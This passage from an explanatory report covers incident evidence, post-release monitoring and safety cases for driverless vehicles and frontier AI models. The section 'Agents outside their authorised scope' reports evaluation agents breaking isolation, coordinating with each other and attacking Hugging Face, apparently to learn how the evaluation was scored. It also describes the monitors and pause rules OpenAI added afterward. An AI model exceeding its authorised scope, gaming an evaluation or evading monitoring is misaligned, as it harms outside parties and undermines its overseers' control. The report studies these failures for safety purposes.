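If the models share even a tenth of their errors, nearly three times as many wrong answers get through. Testing the checker on known errors gives some idea of the overlap, but the errors nobody has noticed are the most likely to be shared.

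Asking a model to check its own work provides even less independence. When Ünal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reconsider its answers, its recall fell from 0.40 to 0.36. This was one model on one task, so it does not show that self-checking always fails.

A table of maximum doses compiled by pharmacists would not share the training data of the assistant or the model that checks it, so it could catch a wrong maximum that both had learned. But the table would still depend on the same conversation. If a user has not mentioned her kidney disease, all three could approve the same dangerous dose. The company would have to remove that shared cause of error separately, for example by having ordinary software withhold any dose until the user has answered a question about kidney disease.

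## Evidence from incidents and monitoring after release

A company can remove a shared cause of error only after somebody notices it, and sometimes nobody does until an accident happens. Investigators who reconstruct the accident may find a hazard that the engineers had not considered when they chose their tests and wrote their proofs.

### What a single incident can prove

A safety argument contains general claims, like the claim that a driverless taxi stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm. One counterexample refutes this claim, no matter how many miles the fleet has driven. A good investigation also identifies the false assumption behind the claim.

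A single incident is weak evidence of how often something happens. If a fleet has had one event in ten million miles, the 95% Poisson interval for its rate runs from one in about 400 million miles to one in 1.8 million. Even this range assumes that somebody would have noticed every such event and that the event did not influence the choice of mileage. The second assumption is often false, because people often start counting when something has gone wrong.

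One incident can indicate that others have happened. In October 2025 the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi drove past a stopped school bus near children getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. The school district in Austin, Texas, alone later documented 19 such incidents.

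### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system (ADS) killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the ADS had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. The system classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly.

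The system detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed it not to brake hard once braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely on the operator instead. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. If the car had braked at 6 m/s² as soon as the system detected the imminent collision, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 16 mph instead of 39.

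The car was probably inside its ODD. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber's system was designed only for routes mapped in advance, and the car was on its second lap of an established test route, on a dry road with street lighting. The system could not handle a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years. But when the city counted pedestrians there at the NTSB's request, it found 66 in one day, although a nearby musical event had probably raised the number. Such a count could have shown Uber that pedestrians used this stretch, which the accident records did not.

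Uber wrongly assumed that an attentive operator would make up for the weaknesses of an unfinished system. It had removed the second operator from its test cars and switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. It had a camera facing the operator but rarely checked what operators were doing. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Those factors matter more for designing a backup than one operator's conduct does, because the NTSB also described such distraction as a typical effect of monitoring automation.

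### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the suspension order from California DMV (2023).

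According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Because the software's response depended on the type of collision, the car pulled out of traffic when staying still would have been safer.

The car was operating under a deployment permit, and *DMV approves use of autonomous vehicles for commercial service* (Paso Robles Daily News) explains that a company must identify its ODD to get one. The DMV did not cite driving outside permitted conditions when it suspended Cruise, so the car was probably inside its ODD. The assumption that failed was about the fallback. A stop at the kerb is usually a better minimal risk condition than a stop in a live lane, but only if the car has correctly identified what it hit and where the person is.

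Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving and running simulations to estimate how often this could happen again. It arrived at one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The incident alone could not have supported even a rough estimate. Waymo's fleet now drives nearly four million miles a week, and at that mileage a fault of this kind would cause such a collision about every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

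The case also shows how much investigators depend on the company. Cruise met the DMV the day after the crash, and the video officials saw ended at the first stop. The DMV says Cruise did not mention the second movement, and that the department learned about it from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Someone who saw only the shorter version could have concluded that the robotaxi responded well to a crash another driver caused.

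### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025 the company released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the interaction between these features and the new method could cause a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

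School buses are part of ordinary city traffic, and nothing in Waymo's explanation indicates that the cars were outside their ODD. The mistaken assumption was that features that had behaved acceptably before the update would still do so afterward. Neither part was new in purpose or obviously dangerous, so testing each separately could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall on 2 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, but no collisions.

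Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it had. Stopping at those times would have restricted the ODD by time of day and removed most of the danger without anyone needing to understand the software. Waymo had evidently not done this by 12 January 2026, when one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin at about 7:55 a.m.

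NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that incident. The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

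Waymo's car had stopped correctly, but the human assistant who was supposed to resolve its uncertainty made a mistake. Uber had also relied on a person to cover for the limits of its software. Uber's operator had to stay alert for hours, while Waymo's assistant had to answer one question, but both companies needed to measure how often human judgement failed before treating it as a reliable check.

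By January, the Austin district had counted 24 violations, some of them after the update (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or police officer at the scene.

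Waymo's chief safety officer has said that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The five other vehicles in the January incident make this plausible. But the claim is about rates, so neither that incident nor the 24 violations can confirm or refute it. Even if it is true, the software had a fault that Waymo could correct in every car, which nobody can do for human drivers.

### From a report to a correction

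NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Since an amendment in June 2025, they have had five days to report the serious ones. These reports can lead directly to an investigation. Two crash reports under the order, along with two public reports of cars getting too close to people in crosswalks, led NHTSA to investigate how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and Waymo reported that the injuries were minor. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had driven carefully enough for school drop-off time.

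The order covers only crashes, so if NHTSA had relied on mandatory reports alone, it would not have learned of the school-bus violations until a car hit a child. The violations became known because buses carry cameras, police issue citations and a school district kept count.

Waymo owns all its cars and updates them remotely, so its recall reports are mostly public explanations of corrections it has already made or started. Two more of these reports, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction zones, include enough dates to compare them with the school bus recall.

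| Fault | First event in the report | Remedy across the fleet | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025, after 56 days | New software |
| Driving into floodwater | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026, the same day | Narrower ODD, through weather controls and maps |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026, after 79 days | Temporary freeway restrictions, then new software |

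Narrowing the ODD was much quicker than finding and correcting a fault, but it was an interim measure. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for floods when it filed the report. On 20 April the car detected the floodwater, slowed down and kept going. The weakness was in how the car responded to what it detected, so better sensors would not have prevented this.

The construction-zone recall shows why a correction can fail. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, and Waymo responded partly by improving its cars' awareness of closures. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between cones. In some cases the software had given priority to avoiding other hazards, which a list of planned closures does not correct. After further incidents led to California's freeway ban in November, Waymo filed another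 recall for closed freeway lanes, though it did not yet have a remedy. On the same day it filed a recall for manual traffic control, following a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes both recalls.

A regulator can withdraw a company's permission to drive when it loses confidence in the company's own corrections. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as reasons that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The crash had happened in commercial service, but the DMV also suspended driverless testing because the test cars might behave in the same way. Cruise could continue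 testing with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, so Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problem before its driverless cars could return.

The NTSB can only make recommendations, which transport companies usually adopt, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) notes. Its investigations are also slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. By then Waymo will probably have changed its software many times, though the findings about assumptions and oversight may still apply.

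Updating a whole fleet remotely spreads corrections quickly, but it spreads mistakes just as quickly. An update introduced the school-bus fault. Waymo installed the correction in stages over 12 days. Staging gives engineers a chance to notice a new problem before it reaches every car, though they can still miss rare faults.

### Testing that continues after approval

European regulators have built this kind of correction into the approval process. Under type approval, an authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells copies of it. EU Regulation 2022/1426 was the first European type-approval framework for automated driving systems. Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the older approach cannot certify these systems because nobody can fully inspect or verify their real-world behaviour in a laboratory.

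Eriksson starts from Jenna Burrell's three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works: its owner keeps it secret, they lack the technical training, or it is a learned system too complex for anyone to follow. He extends these to include behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment. The school-bus fault is a good example, because only a particular interaction between a car and a bus exposed it.

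Eriksson identifies three changes in the regulation. The ODD limits where the system may drive, scenario tests assess the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its parts, and on-road testing and surveillance after sale remove the boundary between testing and deployment. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainties. In his account, regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on sale, and the public become subjects in an expanding laboratory.

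The Waymo cases support much of this description. Each software correction was also a trial of whether it worked, conducted among schoolchildren and road workers who had not volunteered. But monitoring cars after sale is not new, and a regulator that waited for certainty would have to ban all driverless vehicles, including any that prevent injuries. Eriksson's argument is stronger on who carries the risk. If approval leaves questions open, the people on the road are entitled to know what those questions are, and somebody needs the authority to stop the experiment. The DMV used that authority against both Cruise and Waymo.

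### Agents outside their authorised scope

AI agents can harm outsiders before their developer has released anything. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The agents were authorised to act only within the exercise, but between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which were also supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying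 to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The failed assumption was that the environment would contain whatever the agents did. Anthropic has also disclosed breaches by its models during misconfigured evaluations, where the actual boundary again differed from the one people believed they had set. Such an error is like a road closure missing from a taxi's map. Developers can look for these errors by having people test the boundary before a model runs inside it.

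OpenAI first paused all research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It later restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI also strengthened isolation, tightened network restrictions and reduced standing privileges. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on the latest models it meant to deploy. Moving to the stricter environments has been costly and has delayed research.

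OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

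Pausing when in doubt is a sensible fallback, like a taxi pulling over when it cannot determine whether it is still inside its ODD. An hour would have been a large improvement on an attack that ran for days, but it is a long time for an agent, which can delete a database or send confidential files in seconds. The monitors also have to detect the problem, and Help Net Security does not report how often they miss one.

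### What outsiders can see

When a Waymo enters a closed freeway lane, the car is in only one place, where road workers can see it and police can stop it. Passengers may also realise that something is wrong. In May, a couple whose Waymo had driven into a construction zone watched police chase it, according to CBS News. All of these people can produce evidence that Waymo has to answer, without access to its software.

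An agent does not physically move when it leaves its authorised scope, so the people whose systems it reaches may see only unusual network traffic, or nothing. They may also be unable to tell which company's model is responsible. The developer has the best records but may not be checking them. The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum. If developers and victims together notice one breach in four, four known breaches imply about sixteen in total, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the share they notice.

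Stopping an AI agent also achieves less than stopping a driverless taxi. A stationary taxi can still obstruct traffic, but the danger it adds is mostly confined to one spot. A developer can halt an agent by cutting off its computing power, but the files it copied, the messages it sent and the changes it made remain. To correct the incident, the developer must then identify every organisation the agent reached and get its help.

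### Reporting duties for frontier models

Laws on frontier models now require developers to report some incidents, although their triggers and deadlines differ.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
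| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |

The EU's Code of Practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California's definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An incident in which an agent breaks into a company's systems without hurting anyone may not meet any of these descriptions.

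California's law could therefore miss early warnings, much as the crash-reporting order misses school-bus violations. In both cases, the most useful reports would describe events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Requiring a report of every near miss would produce too many trivial reports, so a regulator would need a narrower trigger. For example, it could require a report whenever an agent acts on a real system outside its authorised scope, regardless of how much damage results.

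A reporting deadline has no effect until somebody knows about the incident. A 72-hour limit would not have helped during the week when OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. Reporting duties would also miss harms that nobody traces to a model, such as an injury from its advice on ibuprofen.

### Recall when the weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for all users at once, as Waymo can update its fleet, or withdraw it entirely. It loses both options when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the old version, alter it or pass it on. A hosting platform can remove the download page, but not the existing copies.

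Suppose people have downloaded a model 200,000 times when its developer finds that it gives usable help with a dangerous weapon. The developer publishes a corrected version, which replaces 90% of the copies. Anyone who wants the dangerous help has a reason to keep the old model, so the remaining 20,000 copies are not a random sample. Replacing 90% might therefore hardly reduce the risk, although it would be a respectable response to an ordinary product recall.

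Users are more likely to install a fix for a mistake that nobody wants. A pharmacy chain that runs a downloaded model has good reason to install a version that asks about kidney disease before giving a dose, if it hears about the problem. The developer may not know who is using the model, so it has to publish a warning and hope that those users read it. The developer also receives fewer incident reports, because the model runs on other people's computers.

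Where severe misuse is the concern, publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible, so developers have to base the decision almost entirely on evidence from before release. Waymo could take its cars off the freeways when its software fix for construction zones proved inadequate, but the developer of an open-weight model would have no equivalent option.

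## Safety cases for automated vehicles

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For driverless taxis, it has to explain why the miles driven, test results, design analysis and incident records together justify carrying passengers in a particular city. The method comes from British nuclear regulation, where licensing began after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and operators have to justify the safety of their own plants.

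### The parts and the notations

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the part writers most easily leave out. If the taxi company claims that its cars detect heavy rain and cites a trial under sprinklers on a test track, it still has to explain why the results should hold for rain in the city.

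A complete case also includes its context, assumptions and any counter-evidence. Large cases contain hundreds of claims, so engineers usually draw them as trees, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

Two notations for safety cases are common. Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a London consultancy. The example in the table is invented.

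| Part of the case | GSN | CAE | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | The taxi stops before rain exceeds 7.6 mm/h |
| Argument | Strategy | Argument | The sprinklers match the drop size and rate of local rain, so the track results apply in the city |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | Report on 400 runs under the sprinklers |
| Context | Context | Usually part of the claim's wording | The current version of the ODD |
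| Assumption | Assumption | Often a side-claim that needs its own support | The rain sensor is clean |
| Counter-evidence | Challenge, since 2021 | Defeater, in Bloomfield and Rushby's version | A taxi that kept driving through a heavier shower |

GSN and CAE differ most in how they present the argument. In GSN, a strategy may only describe how the writer has divided a claim, for example "argue over each type of weather". In CAE, the argument has its own box between the claim and its support, which makes a missing reason easier to notice, though neither notation prevents writers from giving a bad reason.

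### A small case for the driverless taxis

Suppose the company's top claim is that the service has no more than two serious crashes per million hours when operating within its current ODD. The context for this claim includes the ODD, the software version, the fleet size and a definition of "serious". The company then divides this limit among four branches. All the values are invented.

| Branch | Most crashes allowed per million hours | Main evidence | What would count against it |
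|---|---|---|---|
| Driving inside the ODD | 1.0 | Scenario tests, driverless miles, proof of the following-distance rule | A common situation that the scenario library lacks |
| Leaving the ODD | 0.5 | Sensor trials, driving logs compared with weather radar, tests of pulling over | Taxis that kept driving in fog or heavy rain |
| Equipment faults | 0.3 | ISO 26262 analysis, tests with deliberately disabled parts, repair records | One event that disables two sensors together |
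| Operations | 0.2 | Measured error rates of remote assistants, maintenance audits, incident reviews | Assistants who answer wrongly more often than assumed |

Applying this structure to the earlier invented example of a million hours shows which branch fails. Driving inside the ODD produced 0.998 expected crashes, just within its limit if none of them came from faults or operations. But the 2,000 hours outside the ODD produced 5.02 expected crashes, ten times the limit for that branch, so the top claim is false. To meet that limit, the company would have to cut the undetected part of those 2,000 hours from 1,000 hours to about 92.

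The company also has to justify the division into branches, because the top claim follows only if the four branches cover every way a serious crash can happen. They do not cover a hacker taking control of the brakes, so the company needs a fifth branch for cybersecurity, and that branch's share of the two crashes has to come from the other four.

Counter-evidence works in a similar way. A reviewer might point out that the taxis get their rainfall figure from a gauge three kilometres away, which can read 4 mm/h while a taxi is in a 10 mm/h shower. The company could answer with data from rain sensors on the cars, weaken the claim by stopping service whenever the gauge reaches 3 mm/h, or keep the claim and count the extra risk against the 0.5. The case should record the objection and the response, so that an engineer who later wants to remove the rain sensors can find out why they are there.

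### UL 4600 and performance indicators

The American standards body UL published UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in 2020, with Phil Koopman as principal author. The standard requires a developer to produce a safety case but does not prescribe a design, a number of test miles or a crash rate. Most of it lists topics that the case must address, such as machine learning, maintenance, misuse and road users who don't follow the rules, along with known pitfalls. A developer who argues that an item does not apply must give a reason. Someone sufficiently independent of the developers then assesses the case.

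Companies can use the lists in UL 4600 to learn from the industry's experience, including accidents they have not had themselves. The lists are less useful for hazards that nobody has met before. The standard also leaves developers to argue for what level of risk is acceptable, so two companies could both conform to it and have very different crash rates.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer true or never was. An ordinary performance figure, such as average waiting time, can get worse without refuting anything in the safety case.

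The claim about leaving the ODD could have an SPI of at most 92 undetected hours per million driven. A fleet of 500 taxis that each drive 16 hours a day covers 56,000 hours a week, which allows about five undetected hours. Each week, the company compares its driving logs with radar records of rainfall. If it finds 12 hours of driving in rain that the taxis failed to notice, it should investigate at once. At the rate in the example, those hours would have caused only 0.06 serious crashes, so the company can use the SPI to discover that a claim is false long before it could from the crash count.

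For the claim that a taxi stopped for a school bus stays stopped, the safety performance indicator (SPI) would have a threshold of a single violation. An SPI is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it, and a developer can't attach one to a claim it didn't think to include in the safety case.

### Aurora's published framework

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, published its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

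- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** the company evaluates and resolves potential safety problems that it finds.
- **Resilient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and in events that nobody can avoid.
- **Trustworthy:** the company itself deserves trust.

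The five headings came from Uber's self-driving division, which adopted them after the fatal crash in Tempe. Aurora bought the division in 2021. This history helps to explain why the last heading concerns the company's trustworthiness. Uber's weak oversight of its test operators would count against a claim that the company is trustworthy, but it would not appear in an analysis of the vehicle's sensors and software.

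Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The approach divides safety into the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. It also requires the company to justify its acceptance criteria, which matters because meeting the wrong targets shows little about safety.

Outsiders can read both frameworks but not most of the evidence behind them. They can notice when a branch of the argument is missing, but can't judge whether a test report justifies the claim that rests on it. That leaves regulators to assess the evidence, and in 2026 several of them took on a formal role in doing so.

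### California's rules of April 2026

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of new rules on 28 April. Some provisions took effect immediately and others in stages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The sections that require a safety case do not specify a later effective date.

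California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case, which must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and must show that safety engineering has ensured that the automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Much of the wording matches a British Ministry of Defence standard, 00-56, which adds that the system must be safe "for a given application in a given environment". California omits that phrase but includes the idea in a list of 14 core elements. The first two are a description of how the company will use the system and the ODD, although a company that tests with a driver on board can leave out the ODD.

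The evidence must address functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Other core elements cover remote assistance, incident response and misuse. A company that leaves out an element must explain why, much as it would under UL 4600.

The DMV examines the case and may consult outside experts. But it may not see the whole case, because applicants submit "a comprehensive description" of the case and a description of the evidence. The rules require only the non-proprietary aspects of the system design. The DMV can request more information, so the depth of a review will depend on how often it does and whether its staff know what to ask.

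For a deployment permit, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires at least 50,000 autonomous test miles across the intended ODD for an ordinary car. For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles with a driver and 500,000 without, and part of each total may come from other states. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury would prove very little about injury risk, because the 95% upper bound would still be 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. Nearly all the support for a car's safety therefore has to come from the argument in the safety case and the other evidence.

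The company must also certify that it has designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving autonomously outside the ODD. No company can literally guarantee this, since a taxi that fails to detect that it has left the ODD keeps driving. The company must separately explain how the system reacts when it is outside its ODD, which suggests that the DMV expects vehicles to leave it sometimes.

A company must submit an updated safety case when it wants to add a type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, change its operating hours or remove a restriction. New software alone does not require one. The update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses changed none of these things, so it would not have required a new application. When a claim fails in service, the DMV can quickly restrict the area, roads, weather, hours or fleet size, and can do so at once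 if there is an imminent hazard. It lifts the restriction when the company has shown how it corrected the problem. The freeway restriction on Waymo in November was an example.

Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonisation of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, approved matching rules for automated driving in two votes, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports. One vote was under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other was under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition.

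The vote did not make the 1958 version law. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the member countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13 of the 62, object. None of the countries that voted in June opposed it, so it will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027.

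The 1998 version, called a global technical regulation, takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the regulation, and to notify the forum if it finds it cannot. American manufacturers currently certify their own vehicles, so the United States would also have to decide who reads their safety cases.

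According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. Manufacturers must support it with simulation, track tests and real-road driving, and must monitor vehicles after release. They also need a safety management system, meaning the organisation's procedures for finding and controlling risks. UN News (2026) reports that this must be audited and cover the system's whole life. Test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria.

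According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That suits a system when nobody can list every situation it might face, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the examiner. Under the 1958 agreement, the examiner is the approval authority in the country where the manufacturer applies. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the authorities' competencies also applied to authorities in receiving countries, and Britain's delegate answered that it applied only to the authority granting approval.

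Mutual recognition could therefore reward manufacturers for choosing the least demanding examiner. This risk depends largely on how far the countries agree about what a good safety case contains. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that they were still discussing the scope of the documentation in February. A guidance document is meant to make the authorities' interpretations more alike. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that its drafters were still restructuring it in spring, with a new version due in September.

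A receiving country does keep some control. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation does not automatically allow driverless vehicles onto public roads, and that they still need national approval. This is sensible, because a safety case built around one country's traffic and weather may not hold in another.

### The Nimrod and the danger of arguing for safety

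On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had recently completed, classed the relevant fire hazard as improbable.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE presented the work as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading BAE's reports.

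A long record of safe operation can have the same effect on a driverless fleet. Waymo's 271 million miles are real evidence about safety in the conditions where its cars drove them, but an engineer who already believes the cars are safe may examine a new hazard less carefully. The Nimrod case also had an independent reviewer, but this did no good because the reviewer did not examine the case. A regulator that receives only descriptions of a case risks the same failure.

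Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, raised a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous results in its favour. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Defenders of safety cases can rightly answer that a good one includes this kind of hazard analysis, but a developer who needs a permit by a certain date still has a reason to stop looking for hazards early.

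Measures of progress can strengthen the bias. Before launching driverless trucks in 2025, Aurora told investors what weighted percentage of the claims in its safety case it had completed. Such a figure helps with planning but can mislead if the weights do not reflect risk. In the invented taxi example, a company that had finished three of the four branches could report 75% completion, even though the unfinished branch accounted for 83% of the expected crashes.

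Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would start from what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system, rather than routinely handed to consultants. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, authors and reviewers record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or an argument might be wrong, and the case is not finished until someone has dealt with each of them. Readers can then see which doubts were considered and judge the answers. This helps only if someone with enough knowledge and independence raises the serious doubts, because an author can fill a case with easy ones.

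Leveson also complained that hardly anyone had evaluated whether safety cases work. Comparing accident rates would take decades, but a company could at least measure how well its reviewers find flaws. Suppose it plants ten flaws in a draft, and the reviewers find six of them along with 30 genuine ones. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft had about 50 genuine flaws, and 20 are still there. The real number is probably higher, because reviewers are most likely to miss the kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant.

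## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier models in 2024. In March, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, which justified the method partly by its use in six British industries. Marie Buhl and four co-authors followed in October with *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Britain's AISI started a research programme on safety cases that year, and its staff have since helped write several templates and worked examples.

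Buhl and her co-authors think developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They count training and fine-tuning as development, and anything from restricted access to publishing the weights as deployment. They don't extend this responsibility to companies that build products on somebody else's model. The developer, which knows the model, therefore has to provide the explanation, and a pharmacy chain that builds on the model has no role in it, even though the chain knows its customers.

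### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues start from the outcome to avoid, a catastrophe involving "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". They describe four ways to argue that a model will not cause one during a fixed period of deployment:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried or somebody asked it to.
- **Control:** restrictions and monitoring around the model would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one.
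- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but will behave as its developer intends, including in situations that nobody tested.
- **Deference:** the developer can no longer judge the model directly, and relies on AI advisers that it has good reason to believe.

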